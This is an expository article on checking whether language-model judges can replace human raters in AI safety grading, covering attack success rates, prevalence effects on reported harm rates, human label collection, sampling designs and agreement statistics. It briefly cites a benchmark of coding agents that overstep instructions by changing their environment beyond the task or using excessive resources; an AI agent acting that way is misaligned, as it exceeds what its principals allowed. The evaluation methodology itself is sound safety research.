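# Validating the Handoff from Human Raters to Model Graders in Safety Evaluation

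## What it means to hand safety grading from people to a model

Developers and outside testers largely measure the safety of a language model by sending it a set of requests and calculating what share of its responses is harmful. People used to do most of the work of deciding which responses are harmful, with some help from crude keyword filters, but language models now do much of it. A language model that labels or scores another model's outputs is called a judge, though the literature also uses the names model grader, autograder and LLM-as-a-judge (LLM is short for large language model). The handoff is the switch from human raters to a judge as the source of labels for a metric. After the handoff, the judge's mistakes directly affect the published figure.

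### Metrics, raters and judges

A safety metric is the figure that the labels feed. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, mostly uses the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test set of 510 harmful behaviours, define it as

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(xᵢ, y)

where y is the harmful behaviour, xᵢ is the model's response to the i-th of N test prompts, and c is 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The formula leaves open who or what supplies c.

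Developers publish similar figures when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. The labels behind such figures often come from model judges. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI used language models to check outputs against its policy. OpenAI also warns that its graders, policies and datasets change, so readers generally should not compare scores across system cards.

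*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges against 6,642 human labels, illustrates what a human rater does. The rater sees the original request and the model's response, and scores the response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or higher, where the model complies at least partly, count as harmful. Hired labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before they could start.

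A judge gets much the same material as text. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the operation as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the context that the evaluator supplies and ŷ is the verdict. In safety grading, x is the response, and C holds the request and a rubric, meaning the written rules for scoring. The HarmBench judge returns a yes or a no. The judge that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built returns more. It first writes out its reasoning, then gives a refusal verdict (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and two ratings from 1 to 5, for how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

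score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer with nothing usable in it.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT define harm differently. Under the HarmBench criteria, a malicious script with bugs in it still counts as harmful, because the model clearly tried to write one. StrongREJECT scores how much the response would help an attacker, so a useless script should earn less. Calling a judge accurate therefore makes sense only if the rubric is named, and the human raters and the judge have to work from the same one. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues put their hand-labelling criteria into the judge's prompt.

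### A judge that is right on 94.75% of items

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful by a human standard that everyone accepts. The model judge flags 450 of the harmful responses and 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Judge clears | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

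Four rates describe this table:

- Prevalence is the true share of harmful responses in the set: 500 / 10,000 = 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags: 450 / 500 = 90%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge clears: 9,025 / 9,500 = 95%. The remaining 5% is the false positive rate.
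- Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct: 450 / 925 = 48.6%.

The judge gets 9,475 of the 10,000 items right, which is 94.75%. Yet it reports a harm rate of 9.25% where the truth is 5%. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by nineteen to one, so a small error rate on the harmless side produces more flags (475) than all the correct detections together (450). The 50 misses pull the total down only slightly. In general,

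reported rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

which here is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925.

The result of that formula depends heavily on prevalence, the share of responses that are harmful. If half the responses in a set are harmful, the same judge flags 47.5% of them, with a precision of about 95%. If only 1% are harmful, it flags 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of its flags are wrong. Missed harmful responses and false flags cancel out when a third of the responses are harmful. An evaluator who tests a judge on a balanced sample and then uses it on a model that rarely misbehaves can therefore greatly overestimate the rate of harm, even though the judge hasn't changed.

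This problem is hard to detect from accuracy alone. A program that marked every response safe without reading it would be right on 95% of the 10,000 items, more than the judge, but would find no harmful responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most existing pipelines still either treat the judge's output as true or apply rule-of-thumb fixes. Evaluators can correct the inflated rate if they keep some human labels to estimate the judge's errors.

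### Four meanings of "the judge can replace the raters"

The sentence may make any of these claims:

- The judge matches a typical rater, in that it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.
- The judge is right item by item.
- The judge gives the right overall rate.
- The judge puts models in the right order, from safest to least safe.

The best-known evidence for model graders compares how well they agree with people to how well people agree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 and human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Matching the level of agreement between people is a low standard when people often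 disagree. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes reviewers' agreement on whether attacks on a chatbot had succeeded as poor to fair, reaching at most 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A judge that matches a typical human rater perfectly can still get the rate of harmful responses wrong. Suppose each human rater misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, as the judge in the example does, and suppose the raters err independently of each other. Evaluators often take a majority vote of three raters, which would miss only 2.8% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag about 0.7% of the harmless ones. The panel would then report a rate of roughly 5.5%, while the judge would report 9.25%, even though it is as accurate as any one of the raters. Running the judge three times would help only if its errors varied from run to run, and they mostly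 seem not to. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges about 500 comparisons of chatbot responses three times each. Every judge gave the same verdict all three times on at least 80% of the comparisons, and one did so on all of them.

A judge can also get the rate roughly right while making many mistakes on individual items. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six jailbreak judges on the same human labels. One of the two datasets held 330 responses, of which 73 (22.1%) were successful jailbreaks. The judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7% on this dataset. Those figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 jailbreaks. Because the 30 false alarms and 18 misses partly offset each other, its reported rate was 25.8%, less than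 four points too high. That error may be tolerable in a headline figure, but the judge is a poor fit for a team that wants to read the harmful responses and fix their causes, since more than a third of the responses it flags are harmless. The close match in rates is also partly luck. With the same error rates, the judge would report about 15% on a dataset where only 5% of responses were successful jailbreaks.

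If three models have true harm rates of 2%, 5% and 8%, the judge from the running example will report 6.7%, 9.25% and 11.8%. It ranks the models correctly even though every rate is too high, but it understates the relative differences between them. The worst model's true harm rate is four times the best model's, while its reported rate is less than twice as high.

The order stays correct because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all three models. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless responses from the 8% model, perhaps because that model writes in a plainer style, it would report a rate of 8.1% for that model and rank it as safer than the 5% model. Ranking therefore still requires some assumptions about the judge's errors, though less than measuring a rate does. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) can make weaker assumptions than research on crowdsourced labels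 usually makes because its goal is only to recover the order.

It is less clear how often real judges meet that condition. Han and Kim compared their judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses from nine systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed poorly with people on individual items (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), yet its ranking of the nine systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.89. GPT-6 Luna did poorly on both measures, with a kappa of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.17. Only one person voted on each item, choosing the answer they liked better, so some of the item-level disagreement is probably noise in the votes. I expect safety labels to be less noisy, but the experiment does not test them.

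A high ranking correlation can also make the judge look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on search engines, points out that high correlations are easier to get when there are many systems and they differ widely. A developer checking whether this month's model is slightly safer than last month's faces a much harder comparison.

The choice of claim can change which judge looks best. Souly and colleagues compared two versions of their judge with human scores. A general model prompted with the rubric had the smaller average error per response (0.077 against 0.084, on a scale from 0 to 1). A small model they trained on the first version's labels was better at ranking jailbreak methods, with a correlation of 0.90 against 0.85. These differences are small, but *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that two measures of performance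 can order judges differently unless one measure always rises with the other.

### Why evaluators switch, and where the practice came from

They switch mostly to save money and time. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people score each of 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. Their judge, running on GPT-4o-mini, could grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 test prompts in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, including the cost of generating the responses. At those 2024 prices, human labels for the 10,000 responses in the running example would cost around $18,000 and the judge's labels under $3. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives the same reasons, along with the growing volume of evaluations.

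Handing grading to a model also affects the raters, whose job involves reading harmful text. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites a study in which data labellers, content moderators and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) faced similar psychological difficulties, but notes that there is little empirical research on red-teamers in particular. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, treat red-teamers' unmet mental health needs as a question of workplace safety. Using a model as the judge reduces people's exposure to harmful text but does not end it, because somebody still has to label the items that test the judge.

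The use of models as graders began outside safety. Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of LLM judges in 2023. They acknowledged that it largely neglected safety, but expected similar methods to work there with a different prompt. Jailbreak researchers of the time often counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 as a dedicated judge. It agreed with their human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge and 70% for a method that mainly detected refusals. The same year, Souly and colleagues found that matching refusal phrases overstated how well attacks worked, scoring responses an average of 0.48 higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 1.

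Model grading soon became normal. In *HELM Safety*, a suite by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, a language model scores four of the five benchmarks. The 2024 judges StrongREJECT and HarmBench are still in use. On the larger of the two datasets in Mu's comparison, StrongREJECT graded 89.5% of items correctly and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES, a newer judge that splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions, reached 92.3%, although its developers also built the dataset.

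*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated data to illustrate a small handoff. A researcher grades 100 answers by hand on a ten-point rubric, finds it slow, and gives the rubric and a few graded examples to a model judge. Before trusting the judge, she runs it on the same 100 answers and finds that it marks them systematically lower than she did.

Handing safety grading from people to a model requires several checks, in a particular order. Evaluators first label a set of responses by hand and measure how well the model's grades agree with those labels. They then test the model grader on outputs from different model families, on unfamiliar material and on responses designed to get favorable grades, and decide whether it comes close enough to human raters to take over. If it does, they correct its reported rates using a small stream of human labels and watch for drift,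 which is a loss of agreement with the intended human standard. They re-audit the grader on fresh human labels, on a schedule or whenever they have reason to.

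## Building the set of human labels the judge is tested against

To test a judge, evaluators need reference labels, which are human verdicts on a sample of the responses the judge grades. People make mistakes and disagree about what counts as harmful, so these labels contain errors, which distort the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity. The test results also depend on how many responses people label and how evaluators choose them.

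### Experts, crowdworkers and users

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends choosing raters by the knowledge the judgement requires. A domain expert is more likely to notice a subtle but dangerous error in medical advice, while ordinary users can better judge whether an answer seems acceptable or trustworthy. Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to recruit in large numbers, but they need more quality control. Experts disagree too, as clinicians do over medical answers, but their disagreements are often more informative than agreement among people who cannot see the relevant distinctions.

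The choice between expert and crowd raters can change the labels a great deal. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Every conversation was labelled by all 123 US raters, of whom 104 remained after the researchers removed careless ones. A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse was true.

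The experts' labels give an unsafe share 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. A judge that matched the experts on every conversation would agree with the crowd only 66% of the time. Adding raters would hardly narrow this gap, because chance has little effect on most majority votes among 104 people. The experts wrote the rating guidelines, so their labels are probably the better standard for a metric that counts policy violations, while the crowd's labels suit a metric of what users find unsafe.

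The crowd's answer depends on who is in it. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation from the DICES dataset in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be waiting. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, a majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call it unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters.

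Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 101,000 ratings that 252 people in the US and India gave to 1,340 conversations. The effect of raters' race on their ratings depended on their gender, most clearly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted especially strongly to more severe harm, although only ten raters identified as Indigenous. A panel of three or five people cannot represent every combination of race and gender, but evaluators can at least record their raters' demographics and look for such differences later.

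Quality control needs care because an automatic rule based on disagreement could throw out sincere minority views. The DICES team looked for raters who worked implausibly fast or gave the same answer throughout. Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, but inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere minority views from careless errors needs more work.

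### How many people should rate each item

Evaluators usually collect three to five ratings per item, because one is usually too few when harms are rare. The human rater in the earlier example misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If that person alone labels the 10,000 responses, about half of the "harmful" labels will be wrong, and even a perfect judge will appear to have a sensitivity of only 49%. If the labels instead come from a majority vote of three such raters who err independently, the perfect judge's apparent sensitivity rises to about 88%.

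Evaluators can save money by asking for a second and third rating only when the first rater flags an item. In this example, that takes about 1.2 ratings per item instead of three, and the perfect judge's apparent sensitivity is 91%. But nobody rechecks the harmful responses that the first rater missed, so the final labels leave out about 11% of all harmful responses, compared with 3% when three people rate every item.

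Studies differ on whether a fixed number of ratings should go towards more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgements and found that the answer depended on the measure. When the measure was the average gap between a model's ratings and people's, more ratings per item helped most, and a reliable comparison took at least 25 raters even with 1,000 items. When it was the number of items on which each model came closer to people's ratings, more items helped most.

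Such calculations can also be too optimistic, because they often treat every rating as independent even though each rater labels many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to simulate two models. One answered as the human raters did, and the other was a copy with 30% of its responses changed at random. On the DICES data, finding a significant difference in accuracy took about 5,000 ratings, at 40 per item. When they ignored that the same people had rated every item, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large between equally good models) fell from 0.045 to 0.019, making the evidence look stronger than it was. On a set of social media comments, accounting for raters working in batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500, but one rating per item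 was enough.

All these experiments compare models with each other, but testing a judge means estimating its error rates on a small number of harmful items. This favours labelling many items once and then collecting extra ratings for the labels that matter most.

### Hiding the judge's verdict from the raters

Raters should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that seeing a model's suggestions can change how people rate. Even a weak influence makes the judge look better. Suppose the raters in the running example would label everything correctly on their own, but adopt the judge's verdict on a fifth of the items it got wrong. They would mark 95 of the 475 false flags as harmful and 10 of the 50 misses as harmless. The judge's measured sensitivity would rise from 90% to 93% and its precision from 49% to 59%.

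Evaluators can also accidentally reveal the judge's verdict, for example by sending raters a batch of only flagged responses. Mixing flagged and cleared responses in random order prevents this.

### Majority votes, adjudication and items with several defensible labels

When raters disagree, the evaluator can take a majority vote, ask a senior reviewer or panel to settle the dispute (adjudication), or keep the full spread of answers. A majority vote is simple, but it gives a 3–2 split and a unanimous verdict the same label. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends keeping the spread for subjective or culturally variable questions. For checkable, dangerous errors, such as advice to take a drug that would harm the patient, it recommends expert review and outside verification. Safety metrics often cover both kinds of question, so one rule for every item may not work.

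A single rater can also consider more than one label defensible. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when an item lacks context or when the rubric leaves a term such as "toxic" partly undefined. Most labelling forms require the rater to choose one answer, which loses information.

Suppose 35% of raters label a response harmful and 65% label it harmless. The 65% may all have been sure, or half of them may have thought "harmful" was reasonable too, in which case 67.5% of all raters would accept that label. A developer who wants to block anything most people could reasonably call harmful would allow the response in the first case and block it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the form tells raters what to do when several labels fit.

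Forcing raters to pick one label when several are defensible affects the choice of judge, because models and people may settle the same doubt differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. They prompted each model for a single label and, separately, for every label that could reasonably apply. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced human labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by the full sets of defensible labels. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the forced labels. Mistral Small ranked second to last by the forced labels but first by the full sets.

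The human data in that comparison are partly hypothetical because the existing datasets held only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they varied this assumption over the range they had measured in the models. The experiments therefore show that forced labels can rank judges in the wrong order, but not how often this happens with real raters. When the researchers assumed that few people would have accepted both labels, comparing the full distribution of forced answers worked nearly as well.

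The simplest remedy is to add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. Raters can instead mark every label that applies, but this takes more effort. Evaluators who already have forced labels can collect both forced and unforced answers on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

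### What discussion and filtering achieve, and what they cost

Evaluators can also ask raters to discuss their disagreements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this while building an Anthropic benchmark of how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Their results show in detail how discussion affects expert labels, although the task is not harm grading.

Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Each of the 135 proposals was scored by four researchers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's discussion.

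| | All judgements | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% (370 comparisons) | 59% (76) |
| After discussion | 49% (353) | 68% (65) |

After discussion, agreement rose only among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, from 53%, which is close to chance, to 68%. These judgements made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion, and agreement across all judgements fell slightly. Averaging a confident researcher's original score with the partner's gave 57%, so the conversations probably added something that averaging could not. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 65 comparisons.

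The transcripts suggest why discussion helps with some disagreements and not others. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% somebody had misread the proposal, in 6% both researchers found the text confusing, and in 9% somebody did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can clear these up. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. These disagreements can remain even when both researchers fully understand each other.

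For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points in a confident judgement made after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the set to 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The estimate is indirect because often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair. They therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, often from different people, and compared the two. The more usual method, which requires one person to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the final labels, so a model's score on the benchmark depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's preferences.

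Filtering out disputed responses makes the labels more reliable, but the test then omits a kind of response that the judge will still have to grade after the handoff. Suppose that 100 of the 500 harmful responses in the running example are disputed, and that the judge catches 60 of those and 390 of the other 400. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but an evaluator who drops the disputed responses will measure 97.5%.

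TASTE offers only weak evidence on whether models do worse where people disagree. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where most outside judgements agreed with the label, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where most did not. Chance could easily explain that difference, and another model, Kimi K3, scored 57% and 56% on the same two groups. Still, an evaluator can avoid the risk with little effort by keeping disputed items in the test set, marking them as disputed and reporting the judge's results on them separately.

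### How many items the test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many harmful items the sample contains, and a random sample contains few when harm is rare. At 5% prevalence, a random sample of 200 responses contains about 10 harmful ones, and could easily contain 5 or 15. If the judge catches 9 of 10, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 99.7%.

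If the judge catches 90 of 100 harmful responses, the estimate is the same but the interval is much narrower, from 82% to 95%. Finding 100 harmful responses by random sampling requires labelling about 2,000 responses, which would cost around $3,700 at the $1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid for five ratings.

The harmless items matter too. If the judge clears 181 of the 190 harmless responses in the small sample, the interval for its specificity is roughly 91% to 98%. Across 9,500 harmless responses, that range corresponds to between about 200 and 850 false flags, in a set with only 500 harmful responses. For an evaluator who mainly wants the overall harm rate, uncertainty about specificity may therefore matter more than uncertainty about sensitivity.

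These intervals assume that the items are independent. An evaluator learns less from ten answers to rewordings of one request than from ten answers to unrelated requests. Evaluators can find harmful items faster by using prompts that often produce them, but the results will apply to later grading only if those items resemble the harmful responses the judge will grade then. Blatant examples would make the judge look more sensitive than it is.

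The evaluator also needs separate items for tuning the judge's prompt and for testing the judge. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) liken trying prompts until one gives the desired result to p-hacking, or repeating an analysis until it looks statistically significant. In their experiments on business texts, choices such as the prompt's wording and the model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

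The smaller the test set, the more the best judge prompt's score tends to overstate its true sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 10 harmful items, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the prompts err independently, the chance that at least one catches all 10 is about 90%. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the chance is lower, but the best score will still tend to be too high. Testing the winning prompt on a fresh set of items gives a fair estimate of its sensitivity.

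Related items belong in the same set, whether that is the tuning set or the test set. When Baig and colleagues tested whether example ratings in the prompt helped models, they divided their data by the research question behind the proposals, because one proposal could appear in several pairs. In safety grading, all the responses to one request should likewise stay together. Any worked examples in the judge's prompt should come from the tuning set.

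### Using the judge's verdicts to choose what people label

The judge can grade all 10,000 responses before people label any of them, so evaluators can use its verdicts to choose the sample. Suppose they draw 300 responses at random from the 925 that the judge flagged and another 300 from the 9,075 that it cleared. On average they will find about 146 harmful responses in the first group and one or two in the second. If they find two, the calculation is:

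| | Responses | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 925 | 300 | 146 | 3.08 | 450 |
| Judge clears | 9,075 | 300 | 2 | 30.25 | 60.5 |

Each response's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of responses labelled in that group, so each cleared response in the sample represents about 30 cleared responses. The estimated sensitivity is 450 / (450 + 60.5), or 88%, close to the true 90%. Without the weights, the estimated sensitivity would be 146 / 148, or 99%, and the estimated specificity would be 66%, far below the true 95%.

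The weights correct the bias but leave a lot of uncertainty. With one harmful response in the cleared sample instead of two, the estimate would be 94%, and with three it would be 83%. An even split is also not the best design for measuring sensitivity, because it finds fewer than two misses on average, while 600 responses drawn at random from the whole set would include about three. The flagged sample mainly measures precision, so evaluators who care most about misses should use most of their labels on cleared responses.

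Some evaluators label only the flagged responses, as one 2026 audit did. Most of the harmful responses are there, but labeling only those leaves out every harmful response the judge missed. The 450 correct flags would be the same whether the judge had missed 50 harmful responses, for a sensitivity of 90%, or 550, for a sensitivity of 45%. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias, which occurs when a test's result determines which cases get checked and the analysis doesn't account for it.

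Even if raters check a sample of the cleared responses and find none harmful, the judge may still have missed some. Suppose they check 300 of the 9,075 cleared responses and find none harmful. This would happen nearly one time in five if the full set contained 50 harmful responses, and about 5% of the time if 1% of the set were harmful. The evaluator can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. One percent of 9,075 is about 91 responses, so the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 450 / (450 + 91), or about 83%. To show that sensitivity is at least 95%, raters would have to check more than 1,000 cleared responses without finding a harmful one.

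When real misses are this rare, human mistakes can easily outnumber them. A rater who wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses would report about 15 false misses in a sample of 300, alongside the one or two real ones. Evaluators should have a second person, preferably an expert, review every apparent miss before counting it against the judge.

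## Measuring agreement between judge and humans

Once people have labelled a test set, the evaluator runs the judge on the same items and compares its verdicts with the human labels. With yes-or-no labels, this comparison produces four counts: harmful responses flagged, harmful responses missed, harmless responses flagged, and harmless responses cleared. Researchers usually reduce these counts to a single statistic, and which one they choose can make the same judge look nearly perfect or barely better than guessing.

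### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and human labels match, which is 94.75% in the running example. The judge's harm rate cannot differ from the human rate by more than the share of items on which the two disagree. Here they disagree on 5.25% of items, and the judge's rate is 4.25 points too high. But when the true rate is only 5%, a judge within that limit can still report double the true rate.

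High agreement also comes cheaply when harm is rare, since two raters who call nearly everything harmless will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa tries to subtract this easy agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach if each gave out labels at random, at the same rates as before. For the running example, the steps are:

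- People call 5% of the responses harmful and the judge flags 9.25%. By chance, both would choose "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.0925 = 0.46% of items.
- Both would choose "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.9075 = 86.21% of items.
- Adding these gives Pₑ = 86.67%.
- Kappa is (0.9475 − 0.8667) / (1 − 0.8667) = 0.61.

The judge's agreement with humans is therefore 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how common harm is in the test set, so kappa changes with prevalence even when the judge stays the same. The table below holds sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95%. Its last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

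| Share of items that are harmful | Agreement | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 94.75% | 86.7% | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 94.95% | 93.3% | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Evaluators therefore cannot fairly compare two judges by kappa if they tested them on sets with different shares of harmful items.

### When a low kappa is a real warning

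A low kappa can be a valid warning about a judge even when raw agreement is high. Statisticians call this combination a paradox, and researchers often treat the low kappa as a false alarm. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, three annotators labelled 200 agent runs. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, agreed with their majority vote on 92.5% of runs about whether the agent had changed its environment more than the task required, and on 93.5% about whether it had used excessive resources. The kappas were −0.01 and −0.02, which means the judge agreed with the annotators no more often than chance would predict.

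With so much agreement, kappa can be negative only if the judge and the annotators never gave the rarer verdict to the same run. Kappa is negative when the product of the two disagreement counts exceeds the product of the two agreement counts. With 15 disagreements, the first product is at most 56, while a single shared rare verdict would make the second 184. If violations were the rarer verdict, as seems likely, the judge missed every violation of either kind that the annotators found, and the agreement figures of over 90% came entirely from runs that both labeled acceptable.

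In other cases a low kappa reflects the choice of test items. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used five model judges to sort prompts into requests for malicious code and requests for knowledge. In one collection, the consensus classified all 320 prompts as requests for malicious code. The judges agreed 98.9% of the time, but kappa was uninformative because chance agreement was close to 100%. No statistic can show whether a judge recognises a kind of item that the test set hardly contains.

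### Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two labels,

Pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. Kappa's chance term approaches 1 when one label dominates, while this one approaches 0. In the running example q is 7.1%, Pₑ is 13.2% and AC1 is 0.94.

Researchers often prefer AC1 for its stability when one label is much more common than the others. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses it because relevant studies are rare among search results. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) reports that AC1 still differed between groups of documents for which kappa had fallen towards zero.

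However, this stability has a serious drawback for safety grading. A program that marks all 10,000 responses safe has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.95, slightly higher than the judge's 0.94. The judge's AC1 also rises from 0.94 to 0.95 as prevalence falls from 5% to 1%, even though about 85% of its flags are wrong at 1%. An evaluator who switches from kappa to AC1 because kappa looks too low may be choosing a statistic that missed harm barely affects.

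Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole data set. Alpha handles any number of raters, items that some raters skipped, and numerical or ordered scores as well as categories. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, it nearly equals kappa unless the raters' flagging rates differ a lot. In the running example, alpha is 1 − 0.0525 / 0.1324 = 0.60. Like kappa, it falls as prevalence falls.

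Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used alpha to test whether six judges gave the same verdict on a response after it was translated into other languages. On replies to requests such as financial advice, Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.09, while Claude Haiku 4.5 matched only 80% of the time but had an alpha of 0.58. Command-A gave nearly every response the same label, so its high match rate is weak evidence that it labeled the few exceptions consistently across languages. GPT-4o-mini matched 100% of the time, and its alpha was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero when every label is identical. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure together. They compared the judges only with themselves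 and each other, so their results don't show which judge was right.

### Statistics for scores

Many safety rubrics ask for a score rather than a yes or no. On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps cost more:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The penalty wᵢⱼ is usually (i − j)², so a one-point gap gets a penalty of 1 and a four-point gap gets a penalty of 16.

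These penalties may not match the way the evaluator uses the scores. If a score of 3 or more counts as harmful, a gap between 2 and 3 changes the label and the published rate, while a gap between 3 and 5 changes neither. Yet weighted kappa penalises the second gap four times as heavily. An evaluator who will apply a cutoff should therefore also compare the resulting labels.

For scores on a continuous scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). One common version, written ICC(2,1), is

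ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

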